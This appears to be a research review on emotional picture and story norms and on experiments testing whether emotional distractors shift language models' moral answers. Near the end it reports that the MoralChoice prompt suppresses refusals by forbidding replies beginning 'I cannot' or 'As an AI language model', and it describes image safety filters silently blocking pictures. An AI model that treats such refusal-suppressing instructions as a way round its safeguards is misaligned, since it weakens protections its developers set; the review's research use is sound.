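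For OASIS arousal, the measured .929 is a little lower than the predicted .94. The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, but men and women differed in what they found arousing. Men's and women's average ratings correlated at .95 for valence but at .83 for arousal, partly because they disagreed about the sexually explicit photographs.

As in OASIS, valence ratings were more reliable than arousal ratings for a set of 1,544 photographs of built environments. Yonekura and colleagues collected about 120 ratings for each photograph and found split-half reliabilities of .975 for valence and .937 for arousal.

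High reliability means that a similar group of people would produce nearly the same averages. But under the formula's assumptions, even a perfect OASIS norm would account for only 57% of the variation in one person's valence ratings and 24% in their arousal ratings.

A different kind of group might also produce different averages. In OASIS, liberals' and conservatives' average valence ratings correlated at .87, but conservatives rated guns, soldiers and police officers more positively than liberals did, and nudity and sex less positively. Riegel and colleagues describe earlier studies in which Brazilians, Chileans, Italians and Bosnians found IAPS pictures more arousing than Americans did, and Swedes found them less arousing. When they compared 40 Iranian and 39 European students' ratings of 170 NAPS pictures, they found no differences between the groups. That is mildly encouraging, but the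 groups were small, and all the Iranians were students who knew English well.

### Why valence survived translation better than arousal

The valence of the IDEST stories hardly changed in translation. Average ratings of the original and English versions correlated at .92 for valence but only .40 for arousal. Differences between stories accounted for 59% of the variation in valence ratings and 16% of the variation in arousal ratings, where differences between readers accounted for slightly more (22%).

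Kaakinen and colleagues suggest that reading a short text produces only weak bodily signals, which makes arousal hard to judge. Arousal also depends more on the reader's own life than pleasantness does. In one of their stories, someone about to give a speech finds that their notes are missing. Almost everyone would call this unpleasant, but people who dread public speaking may find it much more arousing than others do.

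They also point out that some of the original stories had very few raters. This matters for the Turkish and Portuguese stories, whose arousal norms correlated at only .26 and −.07 with the English ones. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the French and English norms correlated at only .46 even though the French originals had an arousal reliability of .87, the same as the average for the English versions. Correcting for the imperfect reliabilities would raise this correlation only to about .53. French and English readers each agreed fairly well among themselves but often disagreed with each other.

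The problem may be partly that the groups used the arousal scale differently. French readers gave their stories an average arousal of 5.41 and Finnish readers gave theirs 3.54, but English readers found the Finnish stories slightly more arousing than the French ones. Such differences lower the overall correlation even when readers of two languages rank the stories similarly. Among the Finnish stories alone, the arousal correlation was .89, perhaps partly because they ranged more widely from calm to exciting.

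Experimenters should use the norms for the language in which the model will read the story. Norms for another language could ruin a selection of stories by arousal, though they would do little harm to a selection by valence.

### The boomerang

Pictures chosen to differ in valence will usually differ in arousal too. Kurdi and colleagues found that arousal was highest for the most pleasant and most unpleasant OASIS photographs and lower for those in between, so a plot of arousal against valence looks like a boomerang. The IAPS photographs form the same shape, and the English versions of the IDEST stories form a flatter one.

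An ordinary correlation doesn't show this pattern. In OASIS, the correlation between valence and arousal was −.06, because arousal falls as valence rises along one arm of the boomerang and rises with valence along the other, and the two trends cancel out. *Beyond traditional stimuli* reports separate correlations for the negative and neutral images in an AI-generated set. Valence and arousal correlated at −.72 among the negative images, where the more unpleasant images were more arousing, and at .65 among the neutral ones, where the more pleasant images were more arousing.

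A common explanation, repeated by Lemos and colleagues, is that one arm of the boomerang consists of things we want to approach and the other of things we want to avoid, and that the stronger the urge, the more aroused we feel. But some of the pattern may come from how researchers ask the question. OASIS raters were told that arousing pictures are "strongly emotional", so a picture that made them feel nothing would hardly count as arousing. The type of scale may also matter. Riegel and colleagues note that the first NAPS ratings, made with a slider, fell closer to a straight line, while later ratings with the Self-Assessment Manikin formed the usual boomerang.

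The shape also depends on what the pictures show. Yonekura and colleagues' photographs of built environments were mostly rated pleasant and calm. In OASIS, pictures of objects had an average arousal rating of 2.84, compared with 3.88 to 4.00 for scenes, people and animals. Shaw and colleagues removed people and animals before choosing their distractors, so they had fewer arousing pictures to choose from.

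Because the ratings form a boomerang shape, some combinations of valence and arousal have almost no pictures. In *A Controlled Study on Evaluation of Thermal Stimulation Influence on Affective Measures* (2023), researchers sorted IAPS photographs into nine groups by low, medium and high valence and arousal. They needed eight suitable pictures per group but found only five unpleasant, calm ones and three neutral, exciting ones, so they dropped both groups. OASIS has more neutral pictures with medium or high arousal than IAPS, but Kurdi and colleagues still wanted to add calm pictures that were clearly pleasant or unpleasant.

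This gives distractor tests the same problem as the comedy clip in the footbridge experiment. If a model changes its moral judgements after very unpleasant photographs but not after neutral ones, either valence or arousal could be responsible. Adding pleasant photographs with the same arousal as the unpleasant ones would help, because arousal alone could not explain a change that occurred only after the unpleasant photographs.

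Matching stories on arousal is only as reliable as the arousal norms. Kaakinen and colleagues think IDEST has enough variety for researchers to vary valence and arousal separately, and this should be easier with the English versions, where the boomerang-shaped relation between the two is flatter. But it may be flatter partly because readers disagreed more about arousal, which would make the arousal norms less reliable for matching.

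### Brain responses to IAPS and OASIS

Ratings depend on what people are willing and able to report, so it helps to know whether the norms also predict a physical response. In *Replacing the Classics*, Mologni, Dell'Acqua and Messerotti Benvenuti (2026) recorded the electrical brain activity of 23 Italian students while they looked at 42 IAPS and 42 OASIS pictures. Each set had equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. The researchers matched the two sets for content, valence and arousal, and the pleasant and unpleasant pictures for arousal.

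The main measure of interest was the late positive potential, a change in scalp voltage that begins a few tenths of a second after a picture appears and is usually larger for emotional pictures. In both sets, it was larger for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, and it did not differ significantly between pleasant and unpleasant pictures. We would expect this if the response depends more on arousal than on valence.

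However, unpleasant IAPS pictures produced a larger late positive potential than unpleasant OASIS pictures, even though the students rated the OASIS pictures as more unpleasant. Two sets matched by their normative ratings can therefore still differ in the brain responses they produce.

Before each picture, the students also saw a symbol showing whether it would be pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. The symbols for emotional pictures produced a larger early brain response than the symbol for neutral ones with OASIS, but not with IAPS. The symbols were the same for both sets, so the students may have learned to expect something different from the OASIS pictures. Mologni and colleagues suggest that OASIS pictures feel more modern and true to life, but warn that the result may be specific to their sample or selection of pictures. Another brain signal that normally appears just before an emotional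 picture did not appear for either set.

The study supports using OASIS alongside IAPS, at least for highly arousing pictures that are very pleasant or very unpleasant. Mologni and colleagues chose photographs of this kind, including erotica, threats and explosions. Distractor tests tend to use milder pictures, such as garbage and pleasant scenery, and people's brains may respond much less to those.

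## Do models register the emotion that people report?

Most recent vision-language models can tell which photographs people find pleasant and which unpleasant. They are worse at telling which ones people find arousing, and they tend to overestimate how strongly people feel.

In a distractor test, a photograph of garbage that people rated as unpleasant is a negative distractor for a model only if the model registers the unpleasantness. Experimenters can run a manipulation check by asking the model to rate the photographs, much as researchers asked people how disgusting they found the bitter drink. Several teams have collected such ratings for whole databases, though mostly out of interest in the ratings themselves.

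Checking whether a model registers the emotion that people report matters most when a distractor has almost no effect, as with the negative photographs that Shaw and colleagues used. If the model can't tell garbage from a meadow, that result doesn't show that it can ignore unpleasant images.

### Valence comes through better than arousal

*Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* (Romeo and Testolin, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three of the strongest models of the time, on the NAPS photographs. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a person in a psychology experiment and asked for every rating ten times. The models rated valence, arousal and "motivational direction" (whether a viewer would want to approach or avoid what the picture shows). For 510 of the pictures, people had also rated six emotions,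 such as fear and disgust.

The researchers averaged each model's ten ratings of each picture and compared these averages with the human averages using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of averages have the pictures in the same order. Across valence, arousal and motivational direction, the correlations ranged from .77 to .91 for GPT-4o, from .71 to .90 for Claude and from .55 to .83 for Gemini.

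For GPT-4o, Romeo and Testolin also measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which was .92 for valence, .85 for arousal and .83 for motivational direction. For pictures of objects, agreement was still .90 on valence but only .66 on arousal. The results for objects are relevant here because Shaw and colleagues' photographs show only objects and scenes.

Nowicki and colleagues collected ratings from seven of their 16 models. They chose six for their skill at naming emotions and later added Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model that generates reasoning before it answers. The table shows the correlation between the models' ratings and the human averages, and between the averages of two halves of the human raters. The LAI-GAI valence figures are for its scale of positive feeling.

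| | IAPS | NAPS | LAI-GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence: average of seven models | .84 | .89 | .96 |
| Valence: Gemini 3 Flash | .87 | .93 | .97 |
| Valence: two halves of the raters | .97 | not available | .98 |
| Arousal: average of seven models | .52 | .52 | .44 |
| Arousal: Gemini 3 Flash | .58 | .74 | .39 |
| Arousal: two halves of the raters | .85 | not available | .69 |

Models vary widely around the average correlation for arousal. On NAPS, Gemini 3 Flash's arousal ratings correlated with people's at .74, but those of Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a small open model, correlated at .08. Qwen's valence ratings correlated with people's at .89. An experimenter could therefore give Qwen clearly pleasant and unpleasant distractors, but matching them on human arousal ratings would do very little to match them on the model's own ratings.

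Other studies found the same gap between valence and arousal. In *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images*, GPT-4's correlations with human ratings were .87 for valence and .72 for arousal. In *EEmo-Bench* (2025), the correlations for a group of medium-sized open models were about .77 for valence and .46 for arousal.

The most recent and broadest evidence comes from Ridoy and colleagues, who asked 17 models to rate the OASIS photographs without mentioning age. The models' ratings correlated with people's ratings at .84 to .92 for valence and .53 to .71 for arousal. The valence correlations averaged .91 for objects and .90 for scenes, so models can recognise that a picture is unpleasant even when it doesn't show a face or a wounded animal.

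### How good is a correlation of .89?

Ridoy and colleagues' median model predicted the average viewer's response better than a typical viewer's own ratings would, with correlations of .89 for valence and .67 for arousal. Two OASIS raters' ratings correlated at .57 for valence and .24 for arousal, so one person's ratings should correlate with the average of a very large group at the square roots of those figures, about .75 and .49.

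Average human ratings contain some noise, so no model can predict them perfectly. Nowicki and colleagues therefore use the correlation between two halves of the human raters as a ceiling. Gemini 3 Flash reached 90% of this ceiling for valence on IAPS, but 68% for arousal on IAPS and 56% for arousal on LAI-GAI.

Nowicki and colleagues set the ceiling too low, because the models predicted the average of all the raters, which is less noisy than the average of half. When the halves correlate at *r*, the reliability of the full average is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), and a perfect predictor would correlate with that average at the square root of this reliability. For arousal, the ceiling rises from .69 to about .90 on LAI-GAI and from .85 to about .96 on IAPS. Gemini 3 Flash's shares then fall to about 43% and 60%, so noise in the human ratings explains even less of the arousal gap than they suggest.

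Some of the gap may come from how researchers ask about arousal. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of .81 between GPT-4o's arousal ratings and people's on OASIS, higher than Ridoy and colleagues found for any of their 17 mostly newer models on the same photographs. Ogg and colleagues modelled their procedure on the original OASIS study and averaged 20 runs. Ridoy and colleagues asked once, for valence and arousal together, with arousal on a scale from "extremely calm" to "extremely activated". The original OASIS instructions described arousing pictures as "strongly emotional", so those raters were answering a somewhat different question.

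The LAI-GAI results also suggest that wording matters. The seven models' ratings correlated with people's at .84 for how calm a picture would make someone, but at .44 for how aroused. However, when Nowicki and colleagues tried 13 changes to their prompt on two models, the average correlation changed by less than .03. That average covered all the emotion scales, so it could hide a larger change for arousal alone.

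### The right order but the wrong strength

A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still be far from them. In an invented example, people and two models rate how disgusting four pictures are, from 1 to 7.

| Picture | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dirty dishes | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Garbage | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Blocked toilet | 4 | 6.5 | 3 |

Model A puts the pictures in the right order but rates every one too high. Its ratings are exactly 1.5 times people's ratings plus 0.5, so the correlation is a perfect 1. Correlation ignores this kind of stretching and shifting. Mean absolute error does not. It is the average distance between the model's ratings *m* and the human ratings *h*:

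(|*m*₁ − *h*₁| + … + |*m*ₙ − *h*ₙ|) / *n*

For model A this is (1 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5)/4, or 1.75 points. Model B puts two pairs of pictures in the wrong order, so its correlation is only .6, but each of its ratings is one point out, which makes its error 1. Model A is better at predicting which pictures people find more disgusting, but model B's scores are closer to people's ratings.

Real models differ in the same way. In Ridoy and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro's valence ratings correlated more strongly with people's than Qwen3.8-27B's did (.890 against .855), but their error was larger (0.81 points against 0.59). When people's ratings of two photographs differed by one point, Luna Pro's differed by 1.34 points on average and Qwen's by 1.04. All 17 models exaggerated the differences to some extent. Romeo and Testolin found that GPT-4o overestimated how strongly people felt the six emotions,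 especially when it rated the feeling as strong.

The stretching does little harm to a simple comparison of pleasant and unpleasant distractors, since it moves the two groups further apart. It matters more for the neutral condition, because a picture of a wall that people rate at the midpoint may not be at the midpoint for the model. It also matters when an experimenter wants pleasant and unpleasant pictures of equal strength.

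However, some of the error may come from how models use the rating scale. Nowicki and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to use the top of the scale sparingly. Its average error on IAPS fell from 1.41 to 1.17 points, while its correlation hardly changed. The same instruction slightly increased the error of Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, so it doesn't help every model. People also use scales differently, as the Finnish and French readers of the IDEST stories did, and we don't conclude that those who give higher ratings feel everything more strongly.

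### Newer models and the trouble with joy

In their other task, Nowicki and colleagues asked models to name each picture's top-rated emotion. Gemini 3 Flash was right for 71% of IAPS pictures and 86% of NAPS pictures, compared with 64% and 74% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 also beat GPT-4.1 on both databases. A model that always answered "happiness" would have been right for 54% of the IAPS pictures, which makes the IAPS scores less impressive.

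On LAI-GAI, Gemini 3 Flash named the top emotion for 63% of pictures, compared with 70% for its predecessor. Nowicki and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reasoning helps with the ambiguous pictures in the older databases but leads models to overthink the clearer AI-generated ones. They evaluated most of the older models in October 2025 and the newer ones in March 2026, so more recent training data could explain some of the changes.

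The detailed results suggest a narrower problem with telling pleasant emotions apart. Several of LAI-GAI's 12 categories are pleasant, including joy, amusement, excitement and two kinds of love. Gemini 3 Flash correctly labelled only 25 of the 150 joy pictures, compared with 61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a drop larger than the difference between their overall scores. It also overused the two love labels, so it probably mislabelled many of the joy pictures as another pleasant emotion.

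Whether a model calls the feeling in a picture of a laughing family joy or love would hardly matter in a distractor test, because the picture is a pleasant distractor either way. When the two models rated the LAI-GAI pictures instead of naming one emotion, each model's ratings had an average correlation of .84 with people's. Ratings are therefore a better check than labels for choosing distractors.

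### One rater asked many times

Repeated answers from a model vary less than answers from different people, so ten replies from GPT-4o are more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. Romeo and Testolin found this lower variation on every scale with ten runs per picture, and Ogg and colleagues found it with 20.

To find pictures that divide people, such as the sexually explicit photograph in OASIS, an experimenter needs the standard deviations of the human ratings, because the spread of a model's replies doesn't identify them. A model's average is also most likely to be wrong on these pictures. GPT-4o's errors were larger where people disagreed more, with a correlation of .69 for the six emotions and .23 for valence, arousal and motivational direction.

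Models can also track the average viewer's ratings while misjudging those of particular groups. Sixteen of the 17 models that Ridoy and colleagues tested gave lower valence ratings on average when told to answer as an older adult than as a young one. The largest difference was on 54 pictures, mostly nudity and erotic scenes, that the database flags as sensitive but that people rated as pleasant. The models rated these pictures 0.85 points lower when answering as older adults than as young ones, whereas real older adults rated them 0.44 points higher than young adults did. Only 25 people aged 60 or over had rated valence, so the size of the human difference is uncertain.

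The models also responded to stereotypes. They produced much the same shift when told that the viewer was retired but not how old the viewer was. It is therefore safest to treat both norms and model ratings as descriptions of an average viewer.

### What safety filters remove

Some models block the strongest pictures and never process them. In Nowicki and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88 images, 58 from IAPS and 15 from each of the other databases. GPT-4.1 blocked 34, all from IAPS. The newer proprietary models they tested, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, blocked none.

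Blocking depended heavily on what the pictures showed. GPT-4.1 blocked nudity and explicit sex. Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked gore, including corpses, mutilated people and flayed animals. It blocked 16 of the 67 IAPS pictures that people had rated highest for disgust, but only 10 of the 372 that they had rated highest for happiness. Of the 15 NAPS pictures it blocked, 14 were disgust pictures.

A filter that blocks the most unpleasant images can unintentionally make a distractor test milder. Suppose an experimenter chooses five unpleasant photographs with average valence ratings of 1.2, 1.4, 2.2, 2.5 and 2.7, which average 2.0 overall. If a filter blocks the first two, the average of the rest is about 2.5. A model with this filter may then seem steadier than an unfiltered one only because its negative distractors were less unpleasant.

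Filtering can also distort the manipulation check. When Nowicki and colleagues removed the 58 IAPS pictures that Gemini had blocked and rescored the other models, the correlations for disgust fell by .03 to .05 in all four open models that had rated the pictures, even though the models' ratings had not changed. With fewer extreme pictures, the remaining ones were more alike and so harder to rank. A fair comparison therefore uses only the pictures that all the models processed. Nowicki and colleagues did this, and their main conclusions held.

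In 61,200 requests, Ridoy and colleagues received only three open refusals but 107 empty replies. GLM-4.5V, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, returned 96 of the empty replies, 92 of them for sensitive pictures. The empty replies were otherwise in the normal format, so a researcher could easily mistake the filtering for a technical fault.

A model can refuse to rate a picture that it has processed. In Romeo and Testolin's study, some replies stated that an AI system cannot experience feelings. The researchers repeated the question up to five times and usually got a number, but still had to discard 6% of Claude's responses on average. A model that refuses to answer a question about its feelings might still process the same photograph when it appears before a moral scenario. Shaw and colleagues avoided most of these problems by removing extreme images, but an experimenter who wanted stronger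 distractors would have to record every blocked picture.

### Pleasantness inside the image encoder

A rating shows how a model answers a question about the picture. A distractor test doesn't include that question, so it helps to know whether the image encoder's output already contains information about emotion.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studied 131 versions of CLIP. Their method measures whether one group of things, such as flowers, lies closer to pleasant pictures than another group, such as insects. We can think of CLIP's numbers for each picture or phrase as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For each flower or insect *w*, the researchers calculated:

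*s*(*w*) = average similarity to the pleasant pictures − average similarity to the unpleasant pictures

In an invented example, if a rose had an average similarity of .30 to the pleasant pictures and .20 to the unpleasant ones, its score would be .10. If a wasp had .22 and .27, its score would be −.05. The researchers then subtracted the insects' average score from the flowers' average score and divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. A positive result means that flowers are more closely associated with pleasantness than insects are.

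They ran 26 such tests on each encoder, using flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and social groups defined by race, gender or age. Some tests used pictures and others used text. In 79% of the 3,406 results, the association ran in the same direction that earlier research had found in people. Such an association is a harmful bias when it concerns social groups, but for flowers and insects it is closer to the ordinary knowledge that a distractor test requires. Encoders that were better at other image tasks tended to show the flower and insect association more strongly.

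Ghate and colleagues took their pleasant and unpleasant pictures from the two extremes of the OASIS ratings, and their pleasant and unpleasant words from a lexicon with human ratings. They wanted these rated materials to give steadier results than the pictures and words in earlier tests. The variance fell by only 4.8% overall but by 34% in text-only tests, so rated words seem to have helped more than rated pictures.

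The test may not isolate emotion, because pleasant photographs often show scenery, and a picture of a flower may be close to them because both contain leaves and sunlight. Tests that compare a flower's name with the photographs avoid this visual resemblance, though the name and the photographs can still share a subject.

Yonekura and colleagues provide more direct evidence with EMOIS (Emotional Impression of Spaces), a dataset of photographs of built environments. They fitted a linear regression from the numbers CLIP produces for each photograph to people's ratings, using 80% of the photographs, then predicted the ratings of the other 20%. They repeated this with 100 different splits. The predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in average valence and 81% of the variation in average arousal. The photographs contained no people or text, so the encoder must have picked up cues in the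 rooms and streets. Predictions from a similar network, trained to classify images without captions, accounted for 78% and 75%.

In CLIP's embedding space, photographs of buildings and rooms with similar valence lay close together, while those with similar arousal were more scattered. The OASIS images were organised about equally well by valence and arousal, with arousal slightly ahead. Yonekura and colleagues suggest that the violent, sexual and threatening pictures in OASIS may make arousal easier to separate.

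So CLIP carries plenty of information about arousal in the OASIS photographs, even though vision-language models rate it much less accurately than valence. Some of that information may get lost between the encoder and the answer. The regression also had the advantage of learning from thousands of human judgements how people use the scale, whereas the vision-language models answered without examples.

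LLaVA-Vicuna, an early vision-language model that joins a CLIP encoder to a language model, named the right emotion for only 33% of the IAPS pictures in Nowicki and colleagues' study. Always answering "happiness" would have been right for 54%. Researchers therefore can't infer from a good encoder alone that the whole model will register the emotion in a distractor.

### Predicting a feeling and being swayed by it

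Conwell and colleagues point out that vision networks predict human ratings of how images make people feel well, even though the networks have no bodily states or conscious thoughts. GPT-4 judged the emotion of images almost as well from written descriptions as from the images themselves. Information about what a picture shows and how people usually react to such things seems to be enough for much of the task.

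The models' replies often fit this explanation. Romeo and Testolin report that many replies were openly guesses about how people would typically react. Others rated the picture from the point of view of a character, such as a hungry person or a vegetarian. The researchers suggest that the models may mainly analyse what pictures mean rather than respond to them emotionally.

*Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (2023) tried to measure something closer to an emotional response. The researchers gave language models emotion questionnaires before and after describing one of 428 situations that would upset most people, and compared the changes in their scores with those of 1,266 people. But a model's anger score could rise after it reads about an insult simply because anger is the obvious answer, and we could not tell from a higher score whether the insult would affect the model's answer to an unrelated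 question.

A distractor test directly measures whether emotional content changes a model's answers, and the model's emotion ratings don't predict the result. A picture of garbage may change the moral answer of a model whose ratings match people's poorly, yet have no effect on one that rates it exactly as people do.

The most useful manipulation check would use the same model and photographs as the distractor test. It would collect the ratings in separate conversations, because asking the model to rate the garbage just before the moral question would draw its attention to the garbage. Even then, ratings that match people's would show only that the model can recognise the unpleasantness when asked. The hit-and-run question is not about the garbage, so the model may not use that ability when answering it.

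## How is a distractor test assembled from the databases?

Shaw and colleagues published their distractors and code, so other researchers can repeat the test or change one step at a time. Some seemingly minor steps affect how the results can be interpreted.

### Choosing the photographs

Shaw and colleagues started with the 900 OASIS photographs and dropped the 346 of people and the 134 of animals. These subjects are the most likely to raise a moral question, since a picture of them can show someone causing or suffering harm. The other 420 photographs showed objects (200) or scenes (220). They then dropped extreme scenes and took the ten remaining photographs with the highest average valence, the ten with the lowest and the ten nearest the median.

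Anyone repeating this should look at the photographs as well as their labels. Two of the OASIS researchers used their own judgement to give each photograph a single category, so a picture filed under "scenes" may still have people in it. Deciding what is extreme also takes judgement, but two researchers who start the final step with the same photographs will end up with the same 30.

However, using the median in that step is a weakness. Half of the photographs are rated above the median and half below, but the median need not be the point on the scale labelled "Neutral", which is 4 in OASIS. If five photographs are rated 2.0, 3.8, 4.6, 5.2 and 5.9, the median is 4.6, but the photograph rated 3.8 is the closest to neutral.

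The OASIS ratings lean towards the pleasant side. Kurdi and colleagues counted 589 of the 900 photographs as positive, so the median is above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Objects and scenes have average ratings of 4.22 and 4.25, and dropping extreme scenes would raise the median further if most of those scenes are unpleasant. The "neutral" photographs may therefore be mildly pleasant. If so, they are not halfway between the positive and negative ones, and a model might respond to them much as it responds to the positive ones for that reason alone. Choosing the ten photographs rated nearest to 4 would avoid the problem.

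Choosing photographs from the ends and midpoint of the valence scale would also favour those that people agree about. Kurdi and colleagues found that raters agreed most about the valence of these photographs, though the pattern was weak. Neither version of the rule takes arousal into account, so the pleasant and unpleasant photographs are probably more arousing than the neutral ones.

### Choosing the stories

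Shaw and colleagues started with the 250 IDEST stories and dropped those with extreme events, a moral lesson or a shift in valence. They divided the rest into negative, neutral and positive bands at ratings of 4 and 6 on the nine-point scale, then sampled ten stories from each band. In one of the negative stories, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs the narrator's sleeve outside a train station. This story may not be morally neutral. A neutral story is about untangling an elaborate hairdo after a party, and a positive one is about a quiet Saturday breakfast with the newspaper.

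IDEST labels 54 stories as having a constant emotional tone, which makes it simple to apply the rule against shifts in valence, but 54 may be too few. Their valence ratings average 4.88, with a standard deviation of 1.47, so if the ratings followed a bell curve, about 15 stories would be negative, 27 neutral and 12 positive. Removing stories with extreme events or moral lessons could easily leave fewer than ten in a valence band.

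The constant stories are also calmer, with an average arousal of 3.45, compared with 4.73 for the tragedies. A looser reading of the rule would keep more of the upsetting stories. For example, a strict reader might exclude the story about the drunk man as a tragedy because it gets steadily worse.

The IDEST stories are written in the first person, whereas the MoralChoice scenarios address the reader as "you". Shaw and colleagues rewrote the stories in the second person, so that the same "you" goes through the story and then faces the moral choice. The IDEST norms still describe the first-person versions. The rewriting also needs careful proofreading. One version of a skiing story has snow whirling "behind me as you speed up", which makes it unclear who is skiing.

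### Are the photographs and stories equally strong?

The photographs come from the two ends of the valence scale, while the stories come from anywhere within a band of ratings. To be a negative distractor, a photograph had to be among the ten most unpleasant that remained, but a story could be rated 3.9 as easily as 2.

To compare the two, we can convert a rating *x* on the nine-point IDEST scale to the seven-point OASIS scale:

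1 + 6(*x* − 1)/8

On the photographs' scale, the stories' boundaries of 4 and 6 become 3.25 and 4.75. Under the rule used for stories, a mildly unpleasant photograph rated 3.2 could have been a negative distractor. The conversion is rough, because people may use the two scales differently, but it suggests that photographs needed more extreme ratings than stories to be selected as emotional distractors. The selection rules are therefore unlikely to explain why the stories had much larger effects.

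Stories near a boundary may also be in the wrong band. The English valence ratings have a standard deviation of 1.67 across stories and a reliability of .97, which implies a margin of error of about 0.6 points for a typical story (1.96 × 1.67 × √(1 − .97)). A new group of raters could easily reverse the order of a story rated 3.8, which counts as negative, and one rated 4.2, which counts as neutral. An experimenter could prevent this by leaving gaps between the bands, or by taking stories from the ends and middle of the scale, as with the photographs.

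### The moral questions

Shaw and colleagues added their distractors to three existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model must decide | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice | Which of two actions it would take | A or B |
| Norm Bank | Whether someone's conduct is all right | good, acceptable or wrong |
| r/AITA | Who is to blame in a conflict | the writer, the other party, both, neither, or not enough information |

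MoralChoice tests what the model would do, while the other two test how it judges what people have done. Similarly, some of the human experiments measured helping and others measured moral judgement.

Scherrer and colleagues based MoralChoice on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Five are about harm: do not kill, cause pain, disable, or deprive others of freedom or pleasure. The other five are about trust: do not deceive, do not cheat, keep your promises, obey the law, and do your duty.

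For the low-ambiguity scenarios, the researchers had GPT-4 write 1,142 situations, each with one acceptable action and one that broke a rule. They removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios, and three annotators then judged whether each remaining scenario had one clearly preferable action. A majority vote decided which to keep, leaving 687. For the high-ambiguity scenarios, the researchers wrote 100 by hand, ten for each rule, and used an older OpenAI model to generate 2,000 more in the same style. After checking, the final set had 680.

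Annotators also recorded which rules each action broke, because an action designed to break one rule often breaks several. Throwing a grenade, for example, breaks the rules against killing, causing pain and disabling.

It helps to report low-ambiguity and high-ambiguity scenarios separately, because a shift away from the preferred action is a mistake in a low-ambiguity scenario, but in a high-ambiguity one it shows only that the model's answers are unstable. Pooling the two groups can suit other purposes. For example, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses both to measure how often two models choose the same action.

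Norm Bank is a collection of human judgements about everyday conduct, which researchers compiled to train Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts. The r/AITA questions come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For these posts, the model being tested must also explain its verdict in a paragraph. Shaw and colleagues scored the explanations for the values they appeal to, such as care, fairness and loyalty, to see whether the moral reasoning changed when the verdict did.

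### Which models received which distractors?

Four models were tested with the stories on all three benchmarks: Google's Gemma 3 4B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first three are small open models with three or four billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All four date from 2024 or 2025 and are much less capable than the strongest current models.

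Only two models, Gemma 3 4B and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL 4B, received the photographs, and only on MoralChoice. Qwen3-VL is a different model from the Qwen3 that received the stories, so only Gemma allows a comparison of stories and photographs within a single model.

Shaw and colleagues also ran follow-up tests with stories and low-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios. They tried smaller versions of the three open models, and versions without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In another test, they told the models to ignore morally irrelevant context. They also compared Qwen3 4B's answers with and without reasoning first, using only 50 scenarios.

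### Where the distractor goes

In the MoralChoice prompt, the story comes directly after "Question:" and before the scenario, and the word "Later" links the two. One example describes a happy morning at the end of a camping trip, with ducklings on the lake and a favourite song on the car radio. The prompt continues, "Later, you are a computer programmer", and asks whether to report a security flaw or exploit it to cause accidents. The camping trip is clearly over by then, but the model has some reason to treat it as part of the question, because it appears under the label "Question:" and exam questions seldom include paragraphs irrelevant to the answer.

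The words "Later, you see the scene in the image" link a photograph to the scenario, which follows directly. This wording leaves open whether the scenario takes place in the pictured scene, and it makes the timing unclear because "later" has no earlier event to refer to. The timing also differs from that of the stories, because a story is finished before the moral choice begins, while the person making the choice may still be looking at the garbage. Wording such as "Earlier, you saw the scene in this image" would match the stories better and make the model less likely to place the accident among the garbage.

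The linking words make little sense without a distractor, so a natural baseline prompt would leave them out. The baseline and distractor prompts would then differ in the linking words as well as the distractor. Comparing negative distractors with neutral ones avoids this problem because both use the same linking words.

In the other two benchmarks, Norm Bank and r/AITA, the stories instead go at the start of the system message, the part of a prompt where developers normally put standing instructions. The conduct to be judged comes afterwards, in the user's message. The r/AITA prompt follows the story with "Later, you are a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas", which changes the role from a person enjoying a day's skiing to a piece of software.

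A model may give the system message more weight than the user's message, or treat a story in the system message as a description of the character it should play. If a model's answers shift more on one benchmark than another, the story's position could be part of the reason. An experimenter could check this by putting the same stories in both positions on the same benchmark.

### Turning probabilities into one number

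For MoralChoice, Shaw and colleagues measured the marginal moral action probability (MMAP), which is the probability a model gives to the rule-following action divided by the total it gives to both actions. "Marginal" means that the probabilities are averages over different forms of the same question. The published prompts all ask for A or B, so the natural forms to average are the two answer orders.

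Averaging over both answer orders is necessary because some models favour whichever answer comes first. Scherrer and colleagues found that several small OpenAI models gave inconsistent answers when the order changed. In the invented example below, the rule-following action is A in one order and B in the other.

| | Rule-following action | Other action | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following action is A | .60 | .20 | .20 |
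| Rule-following action is B | .50 | .50 | .00 |
| Average | .55 | .35 | .10 |

If *M* is the average for the rule-following action and *O* is the average for the other action, then:

MMAP = *M* / (*M* + *O*) = .55 / (.55 + .35) = .61

The division removes the probability of replies that choose neither action, such as the start of a refusal. The MoralChoice prompt also discourages refusals by forbidding answers that begin with "I cannot" or "As an AI language model". Scherrer and colleagues found that a simple instruction like this was enough to get answers from models that otherwise declined some questions.

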